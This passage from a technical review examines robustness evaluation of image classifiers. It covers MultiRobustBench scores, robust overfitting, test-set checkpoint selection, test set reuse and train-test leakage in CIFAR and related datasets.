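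Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the best CR against the elastic attack was 38.48, achieved by Rebuffi and colleagues' l-infinity network, and the best against StAdv was 50.35, achieved by the perceptual network. Neither model was among the top three by average CR.

The average also depends on the choice of attacks. All nine types and all 20 strengths have equal weight, and five of the types limit the l-1, l-2 or l-infinity size of changes to pixels or JPEG coefficients. A list with more spatial attacks would lower most of the scores.

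### Are the models worse than random guessing?

Dai and colleagues correctly conclude that all existing models do worse than random guessing against the worst attack. A CR is relative to a reference accuracy, so 3.30 can't be compared directly with the 10% accuracy of guessing among ten classes. But the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a CR of 3.30 means that the model classifies at most 3.3% of the images correctly under some attack. The other 15 models have lower worst-case scores and therefore even lower limits, so all 16 are below 10% on at least one attack.

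The claim is less remarkable than it sounds, because an attacker aims for wrong answers and can push accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. A model with no robustness ends up near 0%, as the ordinary network on RobustBench does. The claim also concerns only each model's worst attack out of 181. The leading models do far better than guessing against most of the others.

A weakness of the worst-case ranking is that a program that answers "frog" for every picture would outscore every real model. It is right on 10% of the test images under any attack, because its answer never changes. No reference exceeds 100%, so its worst-case CR would be at least 10, about three times the leader's score. (It would be kept off the leaderboard because models must have useful gradients.) The real models score so low that their order means little. If the reference for the worst attack had 50% accuracy,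 the difference between 3.30 and 3.04 would be 13 images in 10,000, which is within ordinary sampling error.

### Larger networks and extra images

The leaderboard models differ in size, data and training method at once, so Dai and colleagues trained their own networks to separate these effects. They used LPIPS, l-infinity and l-2 attacks, as well as the three norms together, and ran each experiment three times. To save computation, they measured l-2 and l-infinity robustness with ten-step PGD and l-1 robustness with Auto-PGD.

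Dai and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. The two smaller networks generally had higher CR, whichever attack they were trained on. This is the opposite of the usual finding for a single norm, where bigger networks are more robust. With l-infinity training, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but lower CR. The researchers think larger networks adapt too closely to the attacks they are trained on. But after LPIPS training, the larger networks did better in the worst case against StAdv and ReColor. All four sizes were trained for the same number of epochs with the same learning rates, but a ResNet-101 may need different settings from a ResNet-18, so the result might not hold for carefully tuned networks.

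To test the effect of extra data, Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with and without a million synthetic images. Each batch of 500 had 150 images from the original training set and 350 synthetic ones. The synthetic images clearly raised average CR for every training attack. With LPIPS training it reached 69.14, which Dai and colleagues call the best result so far. That claim is doubtful, because 69.14 is only 1.38 points above the leaderboard's top score, and they warn that their attacks use less compute, so the scores are not directly comparable.

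The extra images did not reliably improve worst-case CR. It stayed about the same with LPIPS and l-infinity training, fell with l-2 training and rose only with training on the three norms together. The results by attack type partly explain this. After LPIPS training, the extra images raised worst-case CR for LPIPS, the three norms and both JPEG attacks, but lowered it considerably for StAdv and ReColor. They did not improve it for elastic attacks, which set the overall minimum.

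For both experiments, Dai and colleagues again chose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This should matter little for large differences in average CR. Small differences could come partly from the selection, since one network's accuracy may vary more between epochs than another's, which would make its highest value more inflated by chance.

### Average CR rises with training while worst-case CR falls

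The last experiment trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs and evaluated a checkpoint every five epochs. Average CR generally rose during training, while worst-case CR fell. With l-infinity and l-2 training, most of the decline happened in the first 50 epochs, and worst-case CR hardly changed after that. With the three norms together, it fell quickly in the first ten epochs and slowly from then on.

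The explanation is the same as for the program that always answers "frog". An untrained network ignores most of the picture and gets about 10% right, even under the worst attack. As it learns to use the picture, its answers start to depend on things an attacker can change, and accuracy under the worst attack drops towards zero. So the early decline doesn't mean the network has lost a useful kind of robustness.

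With LPIPS training, elastic attacks caused the decline. The worst-case CR for elastic attacks fell during training, while for nearly every other type it was highest at the last epoch. For LPIPS attacks, it began to fall after about 100 epochs, which Dai and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They then added elastic attacks with a strength of 0.7 to the training and used whichever of the two attacks had the larger loss, but the curves hardly changed. Apparently a defender can train against a known attack and still not become robust to it, though the test includes elastic strengths up to 1, well above the one used in training.

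These curves make it hard to choose a checkpoint, because selecting by average CR would favour a network from late in training, while selecting by worst-case CR would favour one that has barely learned anything. Using all 180 attacks for either selection would also put them all in the knowledge set, so the final score would no longer measure performance against unforeseen attacks.

### The leaderboard and its metrics since 2023

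Dai and colleagues planned to add new defences, stronger attacks and other datasets. In December 2025, MultiRobustBench still covered only CIFAR-10, with the same nine attack types and 20 strengths. The maintainers had added a column for computation in petaFLOPs (quadrillions of arithmetic operations) and changed "Extra data" to "Extra Real Data". The change makes clear why Rebuffi and colleagues' network, with its million synthetic images, counted as having no extra data. The maintainers have also added models to the original 16. Wang and colleagues cite a leaderboard score for one of the additions, E-AT, a fine-tuning method that Croce and Hein published in 2022.

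That paper is also the clearest recent use of CR. Wang and colleagues propose Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), which fine-tunes a robust network on one attack at a time and chooses the next according to how much each has recently helped or harmed robustness to all of them. They compare it with leaderboard entries that use similar architectures:

| Architecture | Leaderboard entry | Its average CR | Average CR of CAS |
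|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularization | 58.74 | 61.87 |
| PreActResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17 | 51.89 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Madaan and colleagues, three norms | 63.54 | 61.05 |
| ResNet-50 | Perceptual adversarial training | 58.49 | 57.17 |

CAS has the higher score in one of the four comparisons. Its main advantage is that it needs less computation, about a twelfth as much for the WideResNet, according to Wang and colleagues. The comparison is also between methods with different knowledge sets. CAS trains on 21 attacks, including all three norms, elastic and JPEG attacks and a perceptual one, so its training covers most of the nine types in some form, while manifold regularization trains on none of them. Wang and colleagues don't report the percentage of attacks seen or worst-case CR, the measure on which every earlier model had failed.

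Even they use CR only for this extra comparison. Their main measure is a weighted average of accuracies. On CIFAR-10, it gives the three norms together as much weight as the other 18 attacks combined. To keep the attacks similar in difficulty, they adjusted the strengths of the other attacks until most of them left the starting network with between 20% and 60% accuracy. This requires no reference models, but it makes the test's difficulty depend on one network. On CIFAR-10, CAS scores 51.79% and PCGrad, a far slower method that computes all the attacks at every step, scores 52.07%.

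Other recent work reports plain accuracy instead of CR. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, also with Dai as first author, gives accuracy for each attack, the average across attacks, and the share of images classified correctly under every attack. Talluri also uses average and worst-case accuracy. Plain accuracies don't correct for the difficulty of an attack, but anyone can check them without training a set of reference networks, and a table of them shows which attack a model cannot withstand.

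## Choosing the checkpoint on the test set: the robust overfitting study

For each of their reference networks, Dai and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. In ordinary training this makes little difference, because test accuracy usually keeps improving and the best checkpoint is one of the last. But Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can peak halfway through a run and then fall by eight percentage points or more. The choice of checkpoint can therefore matter more than the choice of training method.

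### What happens after the learning rate drops

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues on a WideResNet-28-10 and ran it for 200 epochs. The training attack was PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They started the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Throughout the run, they tracked the error on training and test images, both unmodified and attacked. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

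Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting. Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy or only the training images would have thought the later network was better.

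The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | l-2 | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
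| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-2 | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | l-2 | see below | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows need some caution. Rice and colleagues took two networks that other researchers had released and trained them further. The l-infinity network started at 66.4% robust error, improved to 62.7% and then got much worse, with a standard deviation of almost nine points over the last five epochs. For the l-2 network, the paper gives the budget as 76/255 in one place, 128/255 in another and 3 in a third. The row is good evidence of a decline, but its percentages are not reliable for comparison with other results.

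Rice and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the learning rate more gradually, but robust error still rose, and the best checkpoint was worse than with the sudden drop. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, the l-2 network began to deteriorate after the ninth epoch, long before any drop. Wider networks were more robust but lost about as much robustness by the end of training. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%.

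The study also tested the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, a PreActResNet-18. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, ended at 48.8% robust error, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 49.1%. Early stopping alone gave 46.9%. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, clearly beat that, reaching 40.2% at the best checkpoint. But with the extra images, robust error varied by almost ten points between epochs and averaged 47.1% over the last five, so the developer still had to choose a good checkpoint.

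### TRADES and the early checkpoint

This makes it very tempting to choose the checkpoint on the test set. Robust training error never turns upward, so developers can't use it to find the epoch where robust test accuracy peaks. But a developer who has plotted robust test error for every epoch can see which checkpoint is best. Choosing it takes no extra work and may lower the reported robust error by eight points.

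Rice and colleagues traced one well-known result to an early checkpoint. TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network to be accurate on unmodified images and penalizes it when an attack changes its output. Its reported robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which researchers generally considered a large improvement over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment and trained to the end, robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the last. They then gave plain PGD training the same advantage by taking its best checkpoint on the test set.

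The introduction to their paper compares 43.2% for PGD training with 43.4% for TRADES, but those two figures come from slightly different attacks. The table compares the two methods under the same attack.

| Network | Robust error under the TRADES attack | Robust error under the attack of Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, early checkpoint | 43.4% | 45.0% |
| Plain PGD training, best checkpoint | 42.3% | 43.2% |
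| Plain PGD training, end of the run | not reported | 51.4% |

The early TRADES checkpoint leads the final PGD checkpoint by 6.4 points but trails the early PGD checkpoint by 1.8 points. The TRADES weights and the attack are the same in both comparisons, and only the point at which PGD training stopped differs. A method can therefore appear to gain several points because its developers chose a checkpoint for it and trained the baseline for too long. Using a validation set to choose the new method's checkpoint would not have removed this error, since the baseline would still have been overtrained.

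The TRADES paper describes training for 100 epochs, with drops in the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90. The public code stops after epoch 76, one epoch after the first drop, and in the reproduction that was the best checkpoint of all 100 by robust test error. Rice and colleagues say that TRADES relied on test set performance here. The code doesn't show how its developers chose the stopping point, and they could in principle have found it some other way. Because training simply ends at epoch 76, people who run the code may not realize that they are using early stopping.

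A rule that everyone must report the last checkpoint would not keep the test set out of the decision, because developers could still use it to choose the number of epochs. Rice and colleagues tried adversarial training with only one attack step per image. A 200-epoch run had 53.7% robust error at its best checkpoint and 59.8% at the end. With a different learning rate schedule and only 50 epochs, the final network had 53.22% robust error. They warn that this works only if the number of epochs is right, because too few leave the network undertrained and too many bring back robust overfitting. A developer who tries 30, 50 and 80 epochs and publishes the run with the best test score has selected on the test set, even though all three networks are last checkpoints.

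AutoAttack offers a partial check on the comparison, since neither team trained against it. In the table of models that Croce and colleagues published in 2021, the early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues has 53.42% robust accuracy, TRADES has 53.08% and the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the other two. Judging by the width experiment, the extra width might add about 1.4 points, which is enough to reverse its 0.34-point lead over TRADES but far too little to explain its nine-point lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues. The AutoAttack results therefore don't settle which method is better, but they do support the claim that stopping at the right time accounts for most of what TRADES seemed to add. Rice and colleagues make the same claim about virtually all the improvements on PGD training up to 2020. That goes further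 than their experiments, because TRADES is the only one of these methods whose training they repeat in detail.

### How much luck is in the best of 100 checkpoints

Even when both methods are scored at their best checkpoint, each score is the maximum of many noisy measurements, so it is biased upward. This bias is separate from the bias of comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last, and it is much smaller.

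Take 100 checkpoints that are all equally robust, with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and suppose that their sampling errors are independent. On 10,000 test images each measured accuracy has a standard error $\sigma$ of 0.5 points. If $c_K$ is the average value of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

$$\text{expected bias} = c_K\,\sigma, \qquad c_{100} \approx 2.5$$

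The winner would therefore score about 1.25 points above its true accuracy. On a sample of 1,000 images, where the standard error is 1.6 points, the bias would be about 4 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, and $c_K$ rises only to about 2.75 with 200 of them.

Real checkpoints show less bias than this, mainly because they find the same images hard. Choosing among them exploits only the part of the error that differs from one to another. Let $d$ be the share of images that exactly one of two checkpoints classifies correctly under attack. If every pair disagrees about equally often, the formula becomes

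$$\text{expected bias} \approx c_K\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

With $d = 10\%$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the square root is 0.22 points, and the bias for 100 checkpoints drops from 1.25 points to 0.56.

After 200 epochs of the CIFAR-10 run, most checkpoints are several points worse than the peak and have no realistic chance of being selected by luck. If only five are serious candidates, $c_K$ is 1.16 and the bias falls to about 0.26 points. Neighbouring checkpoints also have similar weights and disagree on fewer images than distant ones, which lowers the bias further.

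Most of the 8.2-point gap between the best and the final network must be real, because even the pessimistic calculation with 100 independent checkpoints accounts for only 1.25 points of it.

### Stopping with 1,000 validation images

Rice and colleagues measured how much robust error rises when the checkpoint is chosen properly, without the test set. They set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a PreActResNet-18 on the rest and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on the held-out images. That checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the run's best checkpoint, which was chosen using the test set.

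The difference of 0.2 points is 20 images in 10,000, about what the calculation with five serious candidates would predict. The checkpoint chosen on the test set may have scored higher there by luck, or the one chosen on the small validation set may really have been slightly worse. One run is not enough to tell how much each contributed, but their combined effect was small. That is reassuring about checkpoints chosen on the test set in the past, at least for this kind of network and a test set of this size.

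A validation set of 1,000 images was enough because it is only used to compare checkpoints. If two checkpoints differ on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about one point. This is small enough to detect a decline of several points but too large to rank neighbouring epochs. Detecting smaller changes requires more validation images, which leaves fewer for training.

The study doesn't always follow its own advice. Most of its "best" figures, including the 40.2% with extra images, are the lowest test error of the run, while the early stopping figure they are compared with was chosen on the validation set. The result with extra images is almost seven points better, which is much too large a gap for selection to explain. The gain from tuning the learning rate is less certain. Rice and colleagues compared 13 combinations of starting rate, later rate and time of the drop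 by their best robust test error, and the winner had 46.0%, against 46.7% for the standard setting. If all 13 were truly equal and any two of the networks disagreed on 15% of the images, luck alone would give the winner an advantage of nearly half a point. The improvement may still be real, but confirming it would require fresh images.

### One test set for a whole field

A single developer choosing among 100 checkpoints gains perhaps a few tenths of a point. But researchers have compared models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for well over a decade, and each new paper builds on methods that scored well in earlier ones. This could have raised scores across the field without any one team doing anything unusual.

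Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* The original images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under roughly 75,000 keywords. They found the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image, listed the 25 most common keywords for each class and drew unused pictures from those keywords in the same proportions. One researcher selected candidates according to the original labelling instructions, and another reviewed them. The team removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set of about 2,000 was complete.

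All 30 classifiers did worse on the new images. A ResNet with 110 layers fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, for example, and the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. In a larger follow-up that also covered ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split such a drop into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error on the old and new test images, and let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be its error on the two unlimited supplies of pictures from which they came. Then

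$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The adaptivity term is the relevant one for test set reuse, since it measures how much higher a model scores on the old test images because its design depended on them. The distribution term is nonzero if the new images are slightly harder than the old ones. Sampling error on 2,000 images is about one point, too small to explain drops of 4 to 15 points.

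One model's scores cannot separate adaptivity from harder pictures, so Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop changed from model to model. If later designs had gained their extra accuracy by fitting the old test images, the gains should shrink on new ones. They grew instead. The best straight line through the CIFAR-10 results was

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%$$

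so a one-point lead on the old images corresponded to a lead of about 1.7 points on the new ones. Harder pictures can produce such a slope without any overfitting. Suppose that models make ten times as many errors on "hard" images as on the others, and that the share of hard images is 10% in the old set and 25% in the new one. Every model's error then goes up by the same factor, (0.75 + 2.5)/(0.9 + 1), which is about 1.7, and the better models lose fewer points.

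A less noticed experiment from the 2018 paper is more direct because it uses no new images. Recht and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images into five parts. They held out one part at a time as a test set and retrained three networks on the other four parts plus the original test images. If developers had tuned the network designs to the official test set, accuracy should have been lower on the other splits. A WideResNet-28-10 scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five splits, compared with 95.9% on the official one, and the other two networks also scored slightly higher than on the official split. This is good evidence against overfitting in the design of these networks. But the experiment doesn't test the effect of choosing checkpoints that happen to score well on the test set, since Recht and colleagues trained every network anew.

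These experiments measured clean accuracy, mostly on networks with ordinary training. Adversarial training gives developers stronger reasons to consult the test set. Croce and colleagues therefore ran AutoAttack on RobustBench models using the new test set, CIFAR-10.1, with the same budgets as on CIFAR-10. They report that robustness carries over to the new images and that robust accuracy on them "highly correlates" with robust accuracy on the old ones. They plot the relationship but give no coefficient.

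A high correlation between old and new scores rules out the worst case, in which the leading models are better only on the old test images, but it doesn't rule out inflation that affects all models equally. Suppose three networks have true robust accuracies of 50%, 55% and 60%, and selection has added 1.25 points to each, giving old scores of 51.25%, 56.25% and 61.25%. If the new images are harder and lower each network's true accuracy by six points, the new scores are 44%, 49% and 54%. The correlation is perfect, and a reader could attribute the whole 7.25-point drop to harder images, even though 1.25 points of it come from selection.

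A correlation over a wide range is also weak evidence about how close rivals compare. The models in the plot run from 0% to more than 65% robust accuracy, and differences that large dominate the correlation coefficient. On about 2,000 images, the standard error of a robust accuracy near 50% is 1.1 points, so CIFAR-10.1 could not confirm a lead of half a point even if the old test set had never been used before. The images may not be new to every model, either. Several networks in the 2021 list trained on extra pictures from Tiny Images, the same collection that supplied CIFAR-10.1, so the comparison is valid for them only if somebody removed the overlap.

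Selection on the test set cannot explain most of the progress on the leaderboard. The current leader's AutoAttack accuracy is almost 30 points higher than that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, while picking the best of 10,000 equally good, independent candidates would add only about two points. Repeatedly building on earlier winners can inflate accuracy more than a single selection does, but it is very unlikely to add 30 points, and the evidence from new images also counts against this explanation. The order of two entries half a point apart is much less certain.

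### When the last checkpoint is good enough

Most of the leading networks were trained with generated images, which nearly remove the decline that made early stopping necessary. The largest network in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. They also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with different numbers of images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. For each 400-epoch run, they used PGD with 40 steps on a validation set to find the best epoch, then ran AutoAttack on the test set for that checkpoint and the last one.

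| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | −9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | −6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | −5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | −0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | +0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | +0.15 |
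| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | −0.02 |

Early stopping adds nine points when no generated images are used, much as Rice and colleagues had found with a weaker attack. It makes no measurable difference with 500,000 or more generated images, at least ten times the size of the original training set, probably because the network trains on each image less often. With a million generated images, an epoch contains 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, the network trains on each original about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times, compared with 400 times for each original when there is no generated data.

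Longer training also becomes useful again. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the robust accuracy of the last checkpoint from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, the best checkpoint reached 54.57% in a 400-epoch run but only 53.13% in an 800-epoch run. The swings that Rice and colleagues saw with extra images also disappeared, probably in part because Wang and colleagues use a running average of the weights.

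For networks like these, choosing a checkpoint on the test set could hardly improve the score, and comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last would be nearly fair. Both practices become problems again when someone compares such a network with a baseline trained to the end on the original images alone.

Developers still have to choose the other settings, and Wang and colleagues compare those by test accuracy. They tried seven weights for the TRADES penalty and adopted a weight of 5, which gives 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, while 7 gives 63.29% and 6 gives 63.23%. When they trained one configuration five times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Selecting the highest figure might inflate the final network's reported accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Their best CIFAR-10 network beat the previous record among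 models without external data by 4.58 points, and such selection could explain very little of that gain.

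## Test images and near-copies in the training data

A developer who picks the best of 200 checkpoints by test score extracts at most about eight bits of information from the test set, whereas a network trained on the test images can memorise their labels. Few developers would train on test images deliberately, but these images and near-copies of them can enter the training data unnoticed through the official training set, extra pictures from the web or an image generator.

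### What counts as leakage

Robustness papers have no settled definition of clean data leakage. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) uses "leakage" for test images that end up among the extra training images. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy et al., 2023) uses it for testing a retrained network on the same images used to retrain it. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) includes any test data that a model can access during training, and sorts cases by whether labels leak along with the images, whether both copies belong to the same dataset, and whether the copies are identical or nearly identical.

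Clean data leakage, in a sense that covers all these uses, occurs when unmodified test images or near-copies of them reach a model through its training data, extra data or image generator. An attacked test image counts as a near-copy because, at a budget of 8/255, it is almost the same picture as the original.

This definition excludes choosing a checkpoint by its test score, since the test images only help to pick among finished sets of weights. It also excludes training on extra images that don't overlap with the test set. Those images give a network an advantage over networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but the advantage would remain on new images.

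### Near-copies inside the CIFAR datasets

Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, whose creators collected pictures automatically from search engines. The same photograph can appear on many websites with different cropping or colours, so one version could end up in the training set and another in the test set.

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for such pairs. They trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image. Starting with the closest pairs, one annotator then sorted them into four groups: exact duplicates, near-duplicates (the same camera shot, processed differently), very similar pictures, and different pictures. The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

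Barz and Denzler also built ciFAIR, a version of each test set in which new pictures from Tiny Images replace the duplicates. The table gives their duplicate counts and the errors of one network, a ResNet-110. The fifth row is calculated from the others.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates between test and training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
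| Error on test images with a duplicate in training | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error on the full test set | 5.26% | 26.05% |
| Error without those images | 5.41% | 28.3% |
| Error on ciFAIR | 5.77% | 29.24% |

The paper's headline figures, 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100, include duplicates within the test set. In CIFAR-10, 2.86% of test images have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, and in CIFAR-100, 8.91% do. None of the CIFAR-10 pairs is an exact duplicate, so a search for identical files would have missed them all.

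The network classified the duplicated images almost perfectly, but dropping them from the test set raises its CIFAR-10 error by only 0.15 points. The error rises by 0.51 points on ciFAIR, which replaces them with new pictures, because the replacements are harder than the rest of the test set. The network got at least 51 of about 325 replacements wrong, or 16%, about three times its error rate on the original images without duplicates. On CIFAR-100, dropping the duplicated images raises the error by 2.3 points, so leakage accounts for most of the 3.2-point increase on that dataset's ciFAIR version.

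The ranking hardly changed. Of the six network designs Barz and Denzler trained, only two swapped places, on CIFAR-10, and their scores had been 0.01 points apart. Every network trained on the official images is trained on the same copies, so this leakage raises all scores by similar amounts. Leakage through extra data is more likely to change a ranking because only some entries benefit.

### Why one audit finds 3% and another 10%

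Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found about three times as many leaked images in CIFAR-10. They trained hundreds of thousands of small networks, each on a random part of the training set, and recorded how far the true class led its closest rival on every test image. For each test image $x$ they then fitted a linear formula that predicts this lead from the training images a network had seen:

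$$\text{predicted lead}(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i \,\mathbf{1}[\text{training image } i \text{ was included}]$$

A large positive weight $\theta_i$ means that training on image $i$ helps a network classify $x$. For each test image, Ilyas and colleagues took the ten training images with the largest weights and asked nine crowd workers which ones clearly came from the same scene as the test image. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers agreed on at least one of the ten.

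The counts differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Two photographs of one car from slightly different angles show the same scene, but Barz and Denzler's annotator would count them only if the difference took a second glance to spot. The searches also differed. Barz and Denzler examined one candidate per test image, and their stopping rule left the more distant pairs unexamined. Ilyas and colleagues examined ten per test image, chosen for their effect on predictions. They tested this method on satellite photographs with known coordinates, where it found more pairs from the same place than a search by network features did. The lower count therefore probably misses some real pairs.

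The higher count may include some false matches. If the workers' majority vote wrongly accepted 0.5% of unrelated candidates, ten candidates per image would produce a false match for about 5% of the test set. Recht and colleagues mentioned another figure, 8%, in a passing remark cited by Barz and Denzler. At least 3% of CIFAR-10 test images probably have a near-copy in the training set, and up to about 10% may share a scene with a training picture.

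The difference between a near-copy and a helpful training example is one of degree. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for each of about half the test images, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images would make networks misclassify it. Ordinary generalisation also depends heavily on small groups of similar images.

### Copies with a different label

The 2025 audit by Ramos and colleagues covers 20 splits of seven datasets, but not CIFAR. They compared images using the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and counted a pair as identical at a similarity of 0.98 and as nearly identical at 0.95. These thresholds almost rule out false matches but miss many altered copies. When they cropped, rotated or recoloured images as a test, only 16% of the altered copies passed the lower threshold, so the true leakage rates are probably higher than reported.

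Every dataset had some leakage. ImageNet's training set contains identical copies of 1.58% of the validation images and near-identical copies of another 1.78%. In LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, Ramos and colleagues found copies of 10.67% of the test images of OpenImages, another large photo collection.

Leakage can lower a score when test images have different labels in the training data, so estimating its effect requires checking the labels as well as the images. A ResNet-50 classified 80.37% of ImageNet's validation images correctly but only 30.16% of the 789 with an identical copy in the training set. Its accuracy on these was low because 778 of them have a different label in training, which the network had apparently learned. Excluding the 789 images from the validation set raised its accuracy to 81.18%. On validation images whose identical or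 near-identical training copy had the same label, its accuracy was 96.06%.

### Extra pictures from the source of CIFAR-10

Tiny Images is the most direct way for test images to enter the training data of robust models. It is an obvious source of extra pictures similar to those in CIFAR-10, but it also contains the originals of the CIFAR-10 test images.

Carmon and colleagues trained on 500,000 extra pictures from this collection. Before selecting them, they removed every picture within an l-2 distance of 2000/255 of any CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million candidates out of roughly 80 million. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, that distance allows a difference of about 36 levels in each, so the filter catches much more than exact copies. Many of the discarded pictures were probably not copies, since two plain, blurry pictures of different things can be close pixel by pixel.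 The filter can also miss copies, because shifting or mirroring a sharply detailed picture changes many pixels by far more than 36 levels.

Carmon and colleagues then used a classifier to pick the pictures that looked most like CIFAR-10. They trained it on CIFAR-10 training images and random other pictures, but tracked its accuracy during training partly on CIFAR-10 test images. If they used those measurements to decide when to stop, the test set slightly influenced which extra pictures they chose. That would be model selection rather than leakage, since the test images themselves stayed out of the training data.

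*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a different filter for the same collection. The filter compares pictures by GIST descriptors, which summarise their coarse layout, and removes any picture within a set distance of a test image. It removed about one million pictures, and the researchers then checked random samples by eye for remaining near-copies.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents a new selection of images from Tiny Images, also chosen after removing duplicates of the test images. With 500,000 images, it gave 0.71 points more robust accuracy than the set of Carmon and colleagues. Better selection may explain the whole gain, but so could a filter that left in more near-copies of test images. The reliability of a comparison between two such sets therefore depends on how well the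 filtering of each is described.

CINIC-10, a dataset of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10, also contains CIFAR-10 test images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) removed them, which left 260,000 images. Someone who trains on all of CINIC-10 will unknowingly train on test images.

### Pre-training on other datasets

Some developers train a network on a large outside dataset before training it on CIFAR-10. If the outside dataset contains test images, they influence the weights during this first stage, usually with a different label or none. Later training may weaken that influence, and the labelling results from ImageNet show that the influence does not necessarily help.

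Ramos and colleagues report that audits of large pre-training sets have found overlaps with test sets ranging from less than 1% to 21.5%. They also tested OpenCLIP, a network trained on LAION, on ImageNet classes without further training. It correctly classified 67.65% of the validation images that had a copy in LAION, compared with 54.84% of a random sample of the same size. The gap suggests that the copies helped, but images that appear repeatedly on the web may also be clearer or more typical, and therefore easier for any network. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a robust model whose pre-training data is undisclosed.

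### Pictures from a generator

Whether synthetic pictures can leak test images depends mainly on the generator's own training data.

Wang and colleagues made their images with a diffusion model called EDM, which they say was trained for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without external datasets. They generated five million images, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top-scoring 20% in each class, which left one million. They did not filter larger sets, including the 50 million images used to train their best networks.

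A generator trained only on the official training images has no access to the test images, but it can reproduce training images that are near-copies of them. This adds more versions of near-copies that every developer already has. If the generator reproduced them often, the existing leakage might have a larger effect on a network trained with generated images than on one trained on the originals alone.

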